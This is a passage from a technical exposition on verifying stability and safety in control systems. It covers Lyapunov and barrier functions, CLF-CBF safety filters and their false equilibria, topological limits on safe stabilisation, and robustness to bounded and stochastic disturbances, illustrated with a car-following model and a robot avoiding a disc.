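∀ε>0 ∃δ>0 ∀x ( ‖x‖ < δ → [x' = f(x)] ‖x‖ < ε ),

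and their formula for attractivity is

∃δ>0 ∀x ( ‖x‖ < δ → ∀ε>0 ⟨x' = f(x)⟩ [x' = f(x)] ‖x‖ < ε ).

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and ∃ means "there is". The temporal part of the first formula is "always", and that of the second is "eventually always". So once ε and δ are fixed, stability is a safety condition on each trajectory, and attractivity consists of liveness conditions. The quantifiers at the front make both of them properties of the whole set of trajectories.

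The order of the quantifiers matters. If the first formula began with ∃δ ∀ε, a single δ would have to work for every tolerance ε. Every trajectory starting within δ would then have to stay within every positive distance of the equilibrium, which is possible only if it starts there.

Tan and Platzer also give a more general formula with two sets, P and R. It requires that for every ε there is a δ such that trajectories starting within δ of P always stay within ε of R. The formula expresses Lyapunov stability when both sets are the equilibrium, and stability of a larger set when both are that set. When P is the equilibrium and R is a tiny ball around it, the formula expresses a version of stability that tolerates numerical error. Tan and Platzer proved this version for a simplified model of a jet engine, with a ball of radius 10⁻¹⁰.

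Writing out the definitions exposed errors in published work. One set of conditions for Lyapunov functions did not require V to be zero at the equilibrium, although the accompanying method happened to guarantee it. One published Lyapunov function did not fit the equations printed with it, because a term was wrong. A rule suggested for proving the stability of unbounded sets was unsound, because the usual proof needs V to have a positive minimum on a surface around the set, but on an unbounded surface V can come arbitrarily close to zero.

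### Exponential stability with fixed constants

Exponential stability is a claim about the whole set of trajectories as long as the constants α and β in its bound, α × (starting distance) × e^(−βt), are unspecified. Once an engineer fixes α, β and the range of starting states, it becomes an ordinary safety property, because each trajectory either satisfies the bound or violates it at a definite time, so one recorded violation refutes the claim.

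Tan and Platzer express the bound without writing an exponential. They add a variable y to the state, start it at α² times the squared starting distance, and let it decay by the equation y' = −2βy. The claim is then

always ‖x‖² ≤ y.

For the car, α = 2.5 and β = 0.06. From e = 10, y starts at 625 and falls to about 239 after eight seconds, when the actual squared distance is about 28.

The proof of this claim turns the Lyapunov function into a barrier function. The car's second Lyapunov function was

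V = 0.08e² + ((0.16e + v)² + v²)/4,

which satisfies V' ≤ −0.12V and is at least 0.0825 times the squared distance. Define

h = 0.0825y − V.

At the start, h is nonnegative because V is at most 0.504 times the squared distance, while 0.0825y is 0.516 times the squared distance. Since y' = −0.12y, we have h' ≥ −0.12h, which is the barrier condition with γ = 0.12. So h never becomes negative, V never exceeds 0.0825y, and the squared distance never exceeds y.

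The set ‖x‖² ≤ y is the constraint set in this enlarged state space, and h ≥ 0 is a safe set inside it. This construction does not work for asymptotic stability alone, because it gives no rate for building y.

### Region stability

Some machines have no equilibrium to converge to. In *Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, Podelski and Wagner describe a heating system that should bring a plant to between 20 and 25 degrees and keep it there. The heater switches off if its engine overheats, so the plant's temperature sometimes falls on the way up, and it keeps changing within the range afterwards. They define a system as stable with respect to a region if every trajectory is always in the region from some moment on, which is again the "eventually always" requirement.

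They also write that asymptotic stability with respect to a point can be expressed as region stability for every interval around the point. But this condition requires only convergence. For example, Vinograd's system is region stable for every neighbourhood of the origin but not Lyapunov stable.

In *An Algorithmic Approach to Global Asymptotic Stability Verification of Hybrid Systems*, García Soto and Prabhakar derive global asymptotic stability for a class of systems that switch between simple motions. They combine a proof of asymptotic stability near the origin with a proof that every trajectory reaches a certain zone. Their version of region stability requires only that trajectories reach the zone, not that they stay there.

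The zone must be chosen carefully. In their example, a trajectory circles the origin inside a square. On each circuit it moves out to twice its starting distance, then comes back to two ninths of it. A trajectory that starts close to the origin therefore converges, but one that enters near the edge of the square can leave again. A square half as wide works as the zone, because no trajectory from inside it leaves the larger square. They applied the method to a cruise controller for a car with an automatic gearbox and did part of the proof by hand.

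Podelski and Wagner's algorithm proves that every trajectory enters the region and never leaves it afterwards, which is a stronger property than region stability. It first computes an approximation of which states can lead to which later states. It then uses software written to prove that programs terminate to look for ranking functions showing that no trajectory can stay outside the region forever. Finally, it checks that the region is invariant. It returns either "yes" or "don't know".

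For the car and the band |e| ≤ 0.5, the answer would have to be "don't know", because the car crosses the band four times before it settles. A region that also limits speed works better. The level set 0.08e² + 0.5v² ≤ 0.02 lies inside the band, and the run from e = 10 enters it after about 37 seconds and never leaves.

### Turning certificates into formulas

Model checkers are programs that verify temporal formulas automatically and are very effective on systems with finitely many states. To use one on a car, an engineer has to divide the continuous states into finitely many regions. This abstraction works well for many invariance questions but badly for convergence. If one region is "the gap is 1 to 3 metres too long", the abstract system can stay in that region forever, because the abstraction doesn't include the fact that the real car must leave. Podelski and Wagner remarked that, trivial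 cases aside, no known abstraction technique preserved region stability.

In 2025, Battista and Tonetta, in *Deriving Liveness Properties of Hybrid Systems from Reachable Sets and Lyapunov-like Certificates*, addressed this by supplying the missing information as temporal formulas. Their tool handles hybrid systems with several modes, each with its own equations. It finds Lyapunov functions, uses their level sets as regions, and derives formulas that the real system is certain to satisfy:

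- A Lyapunov function gives a liveness formula. If the system stays in the modes where the function is valid, it eventually leaves for good any region where V is bounded away from zero.
- A barrier function gives a safety formula. Once the system is in the region where the barrier is zero or negative, it does not reach a region where the barrier is positive unless it first enters a mode that the barrier does not cover.
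- A computed reachable set gives a sequence. From a given region, the system passes through certain regions in a certain order.

The model checker then tries to prove that these formulas, together with the coarse abstraction, imply the engineer's requirement.

The formulas are simple because the car has only one mode. When |e| > 0.5, the second Lyapunov function V is at least 0.0208, so the liveness formula is "eventually always |e| ≤ 0.5". In every crash state V is at least 2.08, so the barrier formula for the level set V ≤ 2 is "if V ≤ 2 now, then always gap > 0". Together, the two formulas prove the reach-avoid-stay requirement for every starting state with V ≤ 2.

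Battista and Tonetta's main example is a car that overtakes stationary obstacles on a two-lane road, with separate modes for approaching, passing and returning to its lane. The requirement is that whenever an obstacle is ahead, the car avoids the road's edges and the area around the obstacle until it has passed. The tool found the Lyapunov functions in half a second and derived 153 formulas over 40 regions. Three of their benchmarks give an idea of the range:

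| Benchmark | Continuous variables | Modes | What the tool proved | Regions added by hand | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking car | 4 | 3 | passes each obstacle while avoiding the bad states | 0 | 6 minutes |
| Nonlinear motion towards a circle | 2 | 1 | returns to a small region again and again, and avoids a bad one | 11 | 2 to 3 minutes |
| Navigation through a grid | 4 | 25 | returns to a small region again and again | 14 | 4 hours 20 minutes |

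In the navigation benchmark, the model checker took 90 per cent of the time. Another benchmark, with 30 modes but simple motion, produced 1,223 formulas. These systems are small compared with a real vehicle, but Battista and Tonetta say no other tool can prove such properties automatically.

The problem is undecidable in general, so the tool sometimes returns "unknown". This happened for one system with nonlinear motion because the computed reachable sets were too coarse to show that trajectories missed a bad region. The method also requires polynomial equations, which excludes most neural-network controllers unless someone first approximates them with polynomials. Two of the three systems in the table needed regions chosen by hand, and those for the navigation benchmark came from studying simulations.

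The formulas also contain no deadlines yet. Battista and Tonetta suggest using the decay rate of the Lyapunov function to add them. For the car, V is 8.64 at e = 10 with matched speeds. Since V' ≤ −0.12V, V must be below 0.0208 after about 50 seconds, which proves that the car settles within that time. In the model, it takes 34 seconds.

### What the extra expressiveness costs

An engineer can often reduce a temporal requirement to a question about stability or invariance by adding memory to the state. For example, the car must restore a 4-metre gap within ten seconds of the gap falling below 3 metres. If the engineer adds a timer that starts when the gap falls below 3 metres and resets to zero when it reaches 4, this rule becomes "always timer ≤ 10", an ordinary invariance requirement on a system with one more variable. More generally, Battista and Tonetta note that checking any LTL requirement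 can be reduced to checking one of the form "eventually always p" on the original system combined with a finite automaton that tracks progress on the requirement.

The methods for Lyapunov and barrier functions therefore still apply, but to a larger system. Each timer adds a continuous variable. For a Hamilton–Jacobi computation with 100 grid values per variable, one timer increases the car's grid from 10,000 points to a million. Because the timer jumps when it resets, the car also becomes a hybrid system, so a certificate must hold across resets as well as between them.

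There are also more ways to make a mistake in a longer specification. A car that never comes within 3 metres of its leader automatically satisfies both rules about short gaps, so a test campaign may pass every run without ever testing those rules. In LTL, "own acceleration ≤ 0 until v > 0" also requires the gap to start opening eventually. If the leader and follower both stop 2 metres apart, v stays at zero and the follower violates the rule by standing still. An engineer who wants to allow this needs the weaker operator "unless", which doesn't require the second condition to ever occur.

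## Requiring stability and invariance together

Under a reach-avoid-stay requirement, a machine must reach its goal, stay there and never hit anything. The previous sections mostly analysed the closed loop of a given controller. Engineers can also design the controller to enforce both stability and invariance, so that at every control step it computes an action that moves the state towards the goal without leaving the safe set. This often works, but for some tasks no continuous controller can both reach the goal and stay safe from every starting state.

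### A program with two conditions

The *CLF-CBF program* adds a second condition to the barrier condition of a safety filter. It comes from a control Lyapunov function (CLF), a function V that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and that some available action can make fall at every state except the goal. With u for the action, the program is

minimise |u|² + ps²

subject to V' ≤ −cV + s

and h' ≥ −α(h).

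The constant c sets how fast V should fall. The *slack variable* s lets V fall more slowly or rise, with a penalty that the designer sets through p.

The program needs slack because the two conditions can conflict. Suppose a driver sets the cruise controller to 100 kilometres an hour and then comes up behind a lorry doing 80. The controller cannot keep bringing the speed closer to 100 while also keeping a safe distance. Without slack, the program would have no solution and the engineer would have neither guarantee. Slack lets the program relax the Lyapunov condition while still enforcing the barrier condition in full, so the car settles behind the lorry at 80.

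*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) shows that the program always has a solution if there is only one barrier, or if the machine moves only when an action moves it. If there are several barriers and the machine drifts by itself, the barriers can conflict, and slack in the Lyapunov condition doesn't resolve the conflict.

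The proof of convergence requires V to fall at every state except the goal. Where the slack s is positive, V may stop falling, so that proof no longer applies, although the proof of invariance still does. If the machine comes to rest away from the goal, V' is zero there, so s must be at least cV. If s stays constant and positive, the machine may therefore be stuck.

Slack can prevent convergence even when there is nothing to avoid. In the system x' = x + u, x moves away from zero unless the controller acts. With V = x²/2, c = 1 and p = 200, the penalty near zero for the effort needed to push x back is about x², while the penalty for the slack needed to avoid pushing is only about 200x⁴. The program therefore relies on slack, and x settles at 0.1 or −0.1 instead of zero. A larger p brings these resting points closer to zero but never removes them. Reis and colleagues describe the program as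 guaranteeing local stability of the goal, but the goal is unstable in this example, so that guarantee needs a further condition. One remedy is to penalise the distance from a stabilising action, such as −2x, instead of the effort. That action already meets the Lyapunov condition, so the program returns it unchanged and x converges to zero.

Control engineers call resting points like 0.1 *undesired* or *false equilibria*. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) characterises all the equilibria that a CLF-CBF program can produce when the action enters the equations linearly and proposes a modified program.

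### The robot and the disc

The standard example of a false equilibrium is a point robot in the plane that can move in any direction, so that x' = u. Its goal is the origin, and its nominal controller is u = −x, which heads straight for the goal and slows down on the way. The robot must avoid a disc of radius 1 metre centred at (3, 0), so the barrier function is

h = (x₁ − 3)² + x₂² − 1.

Suppose the robot starts at (6, 0), directly behind the disc, and a safety filter with α(h) = h corrects its controller. On this line the filter slows the robot so that h falls exactly as 8e^(−t). After five seconds the robot is about 3 centimetres from the disc, and it keeps approaching the point (4, 0) without reaching it. At that point the nominal controller would command 4 metres per second straight into the disc, and the nearest action that the barrier condition allows is to stand still. The robot therefore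 stays safe but never reaches its goal.

The CLF-CBF program with V = |x|²/2 has a false equilibrium at the same point. V is 8 there, so the slack is 8c. The robot would have to move left to lower V, but moving left would lower h, so no action satisfies both conditions without slack.

A small sideways push frees the robot. When it touches the disc, the filter removes only the part of its motion that points into the disc and leaves the part that runs along the edge. If φ is the robot's angle around the disc, measured from (4, 0), then

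φ' = 3 sin φ.

Any small angle therefore grows by a factor of about 20 every second. A robot at the edge of the disc, one millionth of a metre off the line, needs about five seconds to move around the disc to a point where its path to the goal is clear. The robot fails only if it starts exactly on the half-line behind the disc, which has zero area in the plane. Real sensors and motors are never that exact, so an engineer might reasonably ignore this false equilibrium, except for the time a robot can lose near it.

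### When the robot stays trapped

Other obstacles trap the robot permanently. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) showed in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that a false equilibrium can be asymptotically stable even for a linear system with a single convex obstacle. In 2025 Reis and colleagues extended the test for such stability to several barriers. For a robot like this one, the test compares the curvature of the obstacle at the false equilibrium with that of the level set of V through the same point. The robot slides off if the obstacle is more sharply curved than the level set, and slides back to the false equilibrium if the obstacle is flatter.

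An example is the disc stretched sideways into an ellipse with half-width b, with its nearest point still at (4, 0). A small sideways error then grows at a rate of 4/b² − 1 per second, so it shrinks when b exceeds 2. At b = 2, the ellipse has a radius of curvature of 4 metres at that point, the same as the circle around the goal. At b = 3, the ellipse has two more false equilibria near its ends, at x₂ = ±2.78, and both are unstable. A robot that reaches the near face anywhere between them slides to (4, 0) and stays there.

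Whether the robot gets trapped also depends on the nominal controller. If the controller pulls the robot towards the line x₂ = 0 with strength k instead of 1, the growth rate becomes 4/b² − k. A large k can make even the disc a trap, and a small k can remove the trap at the ellipse.

| Obstacle | Nominal action | Growth of a sideways error, per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | (−x₁, −x₂) | +3 | robot slides off |
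| Disc | (−x₁, −5x₂) | −1 | trap |
| Ellipse, half-width 3 | (−x₁, −x₂) | −0.56 | trap |
| Ellipse, half-width 3 | (−x₁, −0.3x₂) | +0.14 | robot slides off |

Corners make the problem worse. Two overlapping discs of the same size, centred at (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5) in place of the single disc, would trap the robot in the notch between them, at about (3.87, 0), even though it would slide off either one alone. Reis and colleagues proved that a false equilibrium is always stable if as many boundaries meet there as the system has state variables. Near such a corner, each barrier value satisfies h' = −α(h) and falls to zero. In the plane, two barrier values determine the robot's position, so it has to end up in the corner.

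A safety filter can also make a stable system diverge. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems and Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives conditions under which this happens for linear systems when the safe set has a flat boundary. For example, the controller u = −3x₁ − 4x₂ stabilises the system x₁' = u, x₂' = x₁ + x₂. Suppose a filter enforces x₁ ≥ −1 and the system starts at x₂ = 2. Then x₂' is at least 1, and x₂ grows without bound whatever the controller does, because x₂ can only fall if x₁ < −x₂, which the filter prevents. The barrier condition still holds throughout.

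Engineers have tried several ways of removing traps. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) rotate the Lyapunov function so that its gradient no longer lines up with the barrier's. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), Chen, Mestres and colleagues use training instead. They simulate filtered robots from batches of 512 random starts and penalise trajectories that stay far from the goal. The training adjusts the nominal controller, the slope of α and the filter's weighting of different directions, while a constraint keeps the nominal controller stabilising.

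Chen and colleagues' hardest test had five elliptical obstacles inside a rectangular workspace. Before training, the robot had three traps and one unstable false equilibrium. After training, all the remaining false equilibria were unstable, and every sampled trajectory reached the goal. This is good evidence that traps often come from the design rather than the task. However, it comes from simulations of a robot with x' = u in the plane, and they have no proof that the trained loop is free of traps. For a single disc, they expected one unstable false equilibrium to remain, because no linear nominal controller with a safety filter can do better.

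### Why some starts must fail

The remaining failure has a topological cause and does not depend on the choice of filter. Suppose a continuous controller made the goal stable and brought every start outside the disc safely to it. Consider a closed loop of starting states around the disc, all released at once. Trajectories depend continuously on where they start, so the loop can stretch and bend like a rubber band but can't tear. After some finite time, the whole loop would lie close to the goal, in a region too small to surround the disc. It can't get there without tearing or passing over the disc, so any continuous controller that makes the goal stable must fail to bring at least one start there safely.

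The same argument works in three dimensions, with a balloon around a ball in place of a loop around a disc. In short, a region of attraction has no holes. In the disc example, the failing half-line runs from the disc to infinity, so removing both leaves a region without a hole. The car-following example doesn't have this problem, because its crash states extend without limit on one side and no loop can surround them.

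Mestres and Cortés call a CLF and a CBF *strictly compatible* if, at every safe state except the goal, a single action satisfies both conditions with a margin. They show that no strictly compatible pair exists if the unsafe set has a bounded piece, such as a pillar in a room. So if V and h conflict behind a pillar, there will still be a conflict somewhere however an engineer changes the two functions.

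### One function for both requirements

A designer could avoid such conflicts by using a single function to prove both stability and invariance. Muhammad Romdlony and Bayu Jayawardhana proposed this in 2016 with their *control Lyapunov-barrier function*. The function is positive on the unsafe states and zero or negative somewhere in the safe set, and at every safe state except the goal, some action decreases it. Sontag's universal formula then turns the function into an explicit controller that needs no optimisation at run time.

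Philipp Braun and Christopher Kellett showed in a 2017 manuscript that no such function exists when the unsafe set is bounded, which rules out the obvious use of avoiding an obstacle. They published a comment on the original paper in 2020. Mestres and Cortés added that none exists when the safe set is unbounded. Under the original definition, the function must be zero along the whole boundary of the safe set and have only bounded level sets. Together, these results mean that such a function can exist only when the safe set is bounded and has no holes.

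One response is to give up continuity and have the robot pass the disc on the left whenever x₂ ≥ 0 and on the right otherwise. Neighbouring states on either side of the line x₂ = 0 then lead to paths on opposite sides of the disc, so the argument from continuity no longer applies. But near the line, a slightly inaccurate position sensor may make the robot switch repeatedly between the two commands, which can average out to a motion straight at the disc.

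A hybrid controller avoids this by storing the chosen side in memory and changing it only when the robot is clearly on the other side of the line, say by half a metre. The controller must also choose the side discontinuously, because the rubber-band argument also applies to continuous controllers whose memory always starts from the same value.

The other response is to keep continuity and ask for which safe sets a single function exists. Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025), in *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability*, answer this for systems whose equations are smooth and contain the action linearly. They assume that

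- the safe set h ≥ 0 is closed and bounded, with the goal in its interior,
- at every state in and just around the safe set, except the goal, some action makes V fall,
- at every state on the boundary, a single action makes V fall and h rise,
- near the goal, either arbitrarily small actions are enough to make V fall, or a linear controller stabilises the linear approximation with V as its Lyapunov function.

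There is then a smooth Lyapunov function W whose level set W ≤ 1 is exactly the safe set, and at every state except the goal, some action lowers W. Conversely, if such a W exists, W and h = 1 − W are a strictly compatible pair, because any action that lowers W raises h. So if no single function can certify both requirements, every CLF-CBF pair for them must conflict somewhere on the boundary.

The proof first blends the available actions into one controller. Under this controller every trajectory crosses the boundary of the safe set exactly once, if one also follows it backwards in time. W then divides the value of V at the present state by its value at the crossing point:

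W(x) = V(x) / V(crossing point of the trajectory through x).

The denominator is constant along each trajectory, so W decreases whenever V does. On the boundary of the safe set, W equals 1. Suppose x' = −x in the plane, with V = |x|² and the elliptical safe set x₁²/4 + x₂² ≤ 1. Trajectories are straight lines to the origin, and the formula gives W = x₁²/4 + x₂². The level sets of W are therefore ellipses with the same shape as the safe set's boundary, whereas those of V are circles.

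The theorem allows actions of any size, so it does not directly cover a car with weak brakes. It also doesn't guarantee that a given constraint set can be certified. For the following car's second Lyapunov function V, W = V/2 certifies exactly the level set V ≤ 2, but certifying the safe starting states outside that set requires a different function.

### Two controllers are not enough

It is tempting to think that if one controller keeps the system safe and another stabilises it, some third controller must do both. Mestres and Cortés give a counterexample without any hole in the safe set:

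x' = −xu, y' = −yu.

The single action u can only move the state directly towards or away from the origin. With u = 0 the state stands still, which is safe, and with u = 1 it converges to the origin from any starting point. But the safe set has a curved edge that just touches the line to the origin at the point (0, 5). Any movement along that line from (0, 5) leaves the safe set, so a state starting there cannot both stay safe and reach the origin.

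Mestres and Cortés then claim that a strictly compatible pair exists if the safe set is closed and bounded, one controller pushes the state strictly inwards everywhere on the set's boundary, and another stabilises the goal from the whole set. This can't be right as stated. The robot with x' = u, in a round arena with a pillar, meets all the conditions, because one controller can back away from the wall and the pillar, and another can head straight for the goal. Yet their own result about bounded pieces of the unsafe set rules out a strictly compatible pair there. The proof merges V and h in a layer near the boundary, where one action would have to serve both functions. The conditions don't guarantee such an action, but Quartz and colleagues explicitly assume that one exists.

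Their other converse results, which are correct, start from a single controller that is both safe and stabilising. If such a controller exists and the safe set is closed and bounded, then a compatible CLF and CBF also exist, though perhaps with no margin. The proof is short because the controller itself supplies an action that satisfies both conditions. The same is true for unbounded safe sets under some growth conditions, or without them if α may also depend on the distance from the goal. This looser α lets h fall faster at states far from the goal.

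For a closed loop with a fixed controller, Meng and colleagues' theorem already resolves the question of existence. Their paper also contains a slightly weaker converse theorem for reach-avoid-stay requirements, which specify a region to stay in but not the set the system settles on.

### Computing the largest safe region

These theorems show that functions exist but give no practical way to compute the best one. An equation by the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov provides a way to do this for ordinary regions of attraction. Its solution W is below 1 on the region of attraction and equal to 1 everywhere else. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation* (Meng and Liu, 2025) adapts the equation so that W is below 1 exactly where the closed loop converges and stays safe.

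They add up a running cost ω along each trajectory. The cost is zero at the goal and grows without limit towards the edge of the safe set. The total V is finite for trajectories that reach the goal safely and infinite for all others. Rescaling it as W = 1 − e^(−kV), with some positive constant k, turns infinity into 1, and W satisfies

W' = −kω(1 − W).

For the system x' = −x, with every state at a distance of 1 or more from zero unsafe, the cost ω = x²/(1 − x²) gives a total cost of V = −½ log(1 − x²). With k = 2, W = x², which reaches 1 at the edge of the safe region. The cost ω has to rise steeply enough near the edge to keep W from jumping there. If ω were −x² log(1 − x²), which also grows without limit, a trajectory starting at the edge would accumulate a total cost of only about 0.5, and W would jump.

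Meng and Liu also found a way to use existing software for regions of attraction. They multiply the system's velocity by a function such as h, which is positive in the safe set and zero on its boundary. Trajectories follow the same paths but slow down near the boundary and never cross it. A trajectory that would have hit an obstacle now stalls at the obstacle's edge and never reaches the goal. The safe region is therefore the ordinary region of attraction of the slowed system. For x' = −x and h = 1 − x², the slowed system is x' = −x + x³, whose region of attraction is the interval (−1, 1).

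They trained neural networks to solve the equation for an oscillator with up to two obstacles and a model of two electrical generators with up to four. In each case, a solver then verified a safe region larger than any a quadratic Lyapunov function could certify. The verified regions stopped a little short of the true edge, where W is so flat that small numerical errors matter.

Meng and Liu (2026), in *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation*, extend the method to systems whose controller has not yet been chosen. V is now the lowest total cost that any sequence of actions can achieve, and W is below 1 at every state from which some sequence reaches the goal safely. The method avoids the topological obstruction because W need not be smooth and the controller derived from it need not be continuous.

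The length of the shortest safe route around the disc shows why smoothness fails. From (6, 0) the shortest route is 6.34 metres long, 34 centimetres longer than the straight line through the disc, and there is one such route on each side of the disc. The route length is therefore not differentiable along the half-line behind the disc. On either side of that half-line, the direction that shortens the route fastest leads around a different side of the disc, so a controller that follows it has to be discontinuous there.

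Meng and Liu still need to assume that every state near the edge of the safe set has an action that both lowers a control Lyapunov function and satisfies the barrier condition. Neither the Lyapunov function nor the barrier function has to be smooth. Nobody has proved that this compatibility assumption is necessary, and Meng and Liu know of no counterexample.

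## Noise, disturbances and wrong models

The proofs so far mostly assume that the equations describe the machine exactly. In practice, sensors and motors are noisy, the leading car brakes, and engineers fit their models to limited data. How well stability and invariance hold up under such errors depends mainly on whether the errors have a known maximum size.

### Disturbances with a known bound

Consider a system with a single state variable that changes in steps:

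x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k).

Without the disturbance w, the state halves at every step and converges to zero. Now suppose that w can be anything between −0.5 and 0.5. If it is 0.5 every time, the state settles at 1 instead of 0. Nothing worse can happen in the long run, because the effect of each disturbance also halves at every later step. All the past disturbances together contribute at most 0.5 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 1, so

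|x(k)| ≤ 0.5ᵏ·|x(0)| + 2 × (largest |w| so far).

This is an example of *input-to-state stability* (ISS). The general definition, as Schoellig and colleagues give it, has the same two terms:

distance at step k ≤ β(starting distance, k) + γ(largest disturbance so far).

The first term fades to zero with time. The second depends only on the size of the disturbance and is zero if there is none, in which case the definition reduces to asymptotic stability. To prove ISS, an engineer looks for a Lyapunov function that satisfies

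V(next state) − V(present state) ≤ −α(distance) + σ(|w|),

where α and σ are increasing functions that start at zero. In the example, V = |x| changes by at most −0.5|x| + |w|, so it falls whenever the state is more than twice the size of the disturbance.

If disturbances persist, the state converges only to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Engineers call this *practical stability*. Here the neighbourhood is |x| ≤ 1.

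The same interval is *robustly invariant*, meaning no allowed disturbance can take the state out of it. From x = 1, the next state under the worst disturbance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. No smaller interval around zero has this property. So with bounded disturbances, the two guarantees give the same interval in this example.

ISS makes a machine safe only if the neighbourhood fits inside the constraint set. For the following car, the natural disturbance is the leader's acceleration d, which adds a term to the second equation:

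v' = −0.16e − 0.16v + d.

The loop is input-to-state stable for disturbances of any size. If the follower starts at its equilibrium, the gap error can reach about 20 metres for each 1 m/s² of leader acceleration. The error is largest when the leader switches between speeding up and braking every eight seconds, in time with the follower's own oscillation. A leader whose acceleration stays within 0.24 m/s² in either direction cannot cause a crash, but one that reaches 0.25 m/s² can. The follower also hits a leader that only brakes, at 0.53 m/s² for eight seconds, losing about 4 m/s.

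A safety filter can allow for the leader's braking when it computes the safe set. With brakes of 2 metres per second squared and a closing speed of 6 metres per second, the safe set began at a gap of 9 metres when the leader did not brake. If the leader may brake at up to 1 metre per second squared, the follower can, in the worst case, reduce the closing speed by only 1 metre per second each second, so the safe set begins at 18 metres. If the leader can brake as hard as the follower, the closing speed may not fall until the leader stops, so the safe set must also depend on the cars' actual speeds.

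### Safe sets that swell

A controller can make a set invariant in the model and lose it to a modest disturbance. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, give the example

x' = −x + x²u,

where the safe set is x ≤ 2. Doing nothing (u = 0) is a valid safe controller, because x then decays to zero from any positive start. But if an actuator error makes the input 1 instead of 0, a state that starts at 2 goes to infinity in about 0.7 units of time.

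Their remedy is to accept a slightly larger set. A set h ≥ 0 is *input-to-state safe* if, for disturbances up to size d, the set

h ≥ −γ(d)

is forward invariant, where γ is again an increasing function that starts at zero. The safe set swells with the disturbance and returns to its original size when the disturbance is absent. To obtain this property, Kolathaya and Ames add a term that pushes the state inwards, most strongly where the input has most effect on h. In the example the new controller is u = −x², and their bound for an error of size d is x ≤ 2 + d²/4. This is cautious. At x = 2, the new controller pushes the state inwards for every error below 4.5, so the original set is still invariant when d is 1.

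Nanayakkara and colleagues combine this approach with an older one. Let g be the size of the effect that one unit of input has on h'. An input error of size d can then lower h' by at most g·d. They require the controller to satisfy, in the undisturbed model,

h' ≥ −α(h) + c₁g + c₂g².

If d is at most c₁, the linear term covers the whole loss and the original set stays invariant. If d is larger, the remaining loss is at most (d − c₁)²/(4c₂), and the invariant set grows accordingly. Using the squared term alone gives Kolathaya and Ames's version, which in general guarantees invariance only for an enlarged set. Using the linear term alone keeps the original set invariant when d is at most c₁, but guarantees nothing when d is larger.

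The method also covers errors in the measured state, since these errors make the controller apply the wrong input. The designer can build the controller without knowing the size of the error, but needs to know it to work out what the controller guarantees. However, a suitable h is certain to exist only if the inputs are unlimited. For example, a car that is already braking fully cannot brake harder to meet a stricter condition.

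### Noise without a bound

Now let w in the one-variable example be Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Large values are rare, but any value is possible.

Stability survives in a weaker form. At each step the variance of x shrinks to a quarter and then grows by 1, so it approaches 1/(1 − ¼), or about 1.33, and stays there. Control theorists call such a system *mean-square bounded*. The stochastic version of Lyapunov's condition proves this without solving for the variance. It requires that

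expected V(next state) − V(present state) ≤ −ℓ(present state) + c,

where ℓ is positive away from the equilibrium and c is a constant that represents the noise. The long-run average of ℓ is then at most c. With V = x², the left-hand side is exactly −0.75x² + 1, so the average of x² is at most 1/0.75, which is again 1.33.

With this noise, no bounded interval is invariant, however large. The interval |x| ≤ 5 extends more than four standard deviations in each direction, but from any state inside it, the next step leads outside with a probability of at least 5.7 in ten million. Because this applies at every step, the probability of staying inside forever is zero. On average the state leaves after some 70,000 steps, or about two hours at ten steps a second.

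Under unbounded noise, stability still holds on average, but invariance holds only with some probability over a finite time. The state has about a 98.5 per cent chance of staying within |x| ≤ 5 for 1,000 steps, but almost no chance of staying there for a million. Calling a noisy machine "safe with probability 0.99" therefore means little unless the length of time is also given.

The finite time can be very long. If the limit is 10 instead of 5, the average time to leave rises to hundreds of millions of years. But that figure holds only if the noise is Gaussian even at sizes far beyond any an engineer could have measured. If one step in a million adds a jolt of size 20, the average falls to about a million steps, or 28 hours, although the variance hardly changes.

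### Supermartingale certificates

To bound such probabilities, researchers use a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value is never more than its present value. An example is a gambler's money in a casino that favours the house. If the gambler starts with £1 and cannot go into debt, the probability of ever reaching £10 is at most one in ten. In general, if a nonnegative supermartingale starts at V₀, the probability that it ever reaches a level λ is at most V₀/λ.

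A Lyapunov or barrier function can take the place of the gambler's money. The table lists conditions on how the function's expected value changes at each step, and what each condition implies. V₀ is the function's initial value, and λ is its smallest value on the unsafe states.

| Requirement | Expected change in V per step | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Never reach an unsafe state | at most 0 | probability of failure at most V₀/λ |
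| Avoid unsafe states for N steps | at most c | probability of failure at most (V₀ + cN)/λ |
| Reach a region that the noise can't push the state out of | at most −ε outside the region | success is certain, after V₀/ε steps on average at most |
| Reach a target before any unsafe state | at most −ε outside the target | probability of success at least 1 − V₀/λ |

The guarantee in the top row can hold for ever only if the noise dies away as the state approaches the equilibrium, or if something else keeps the state from being thrown out. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) assumes that the noise is zero at the equilibrium. In its continuous-time setting, a state that starts in a level set V < c stays there for ever with probability at least 1 − V₀/c, where V₀ is the value of V at the starting state.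 If the expected value of V strictly decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium, the state also converges to the equilibrium with at least that probability. The region of attraction is then a family of regions, one for each probability of converging.

Changing the example shows how much this assumption matters. If the noise is proportional to the state, the system becomes x(k+1) = (0.5 + 0.5w)x, where w is again Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. On average, x² then halves at every step. A state that starts at 1 therefore has at most a 1 in 25 chance of ever exceeding 5, whereas with constant noise it was certain to exceed 5 eventually.

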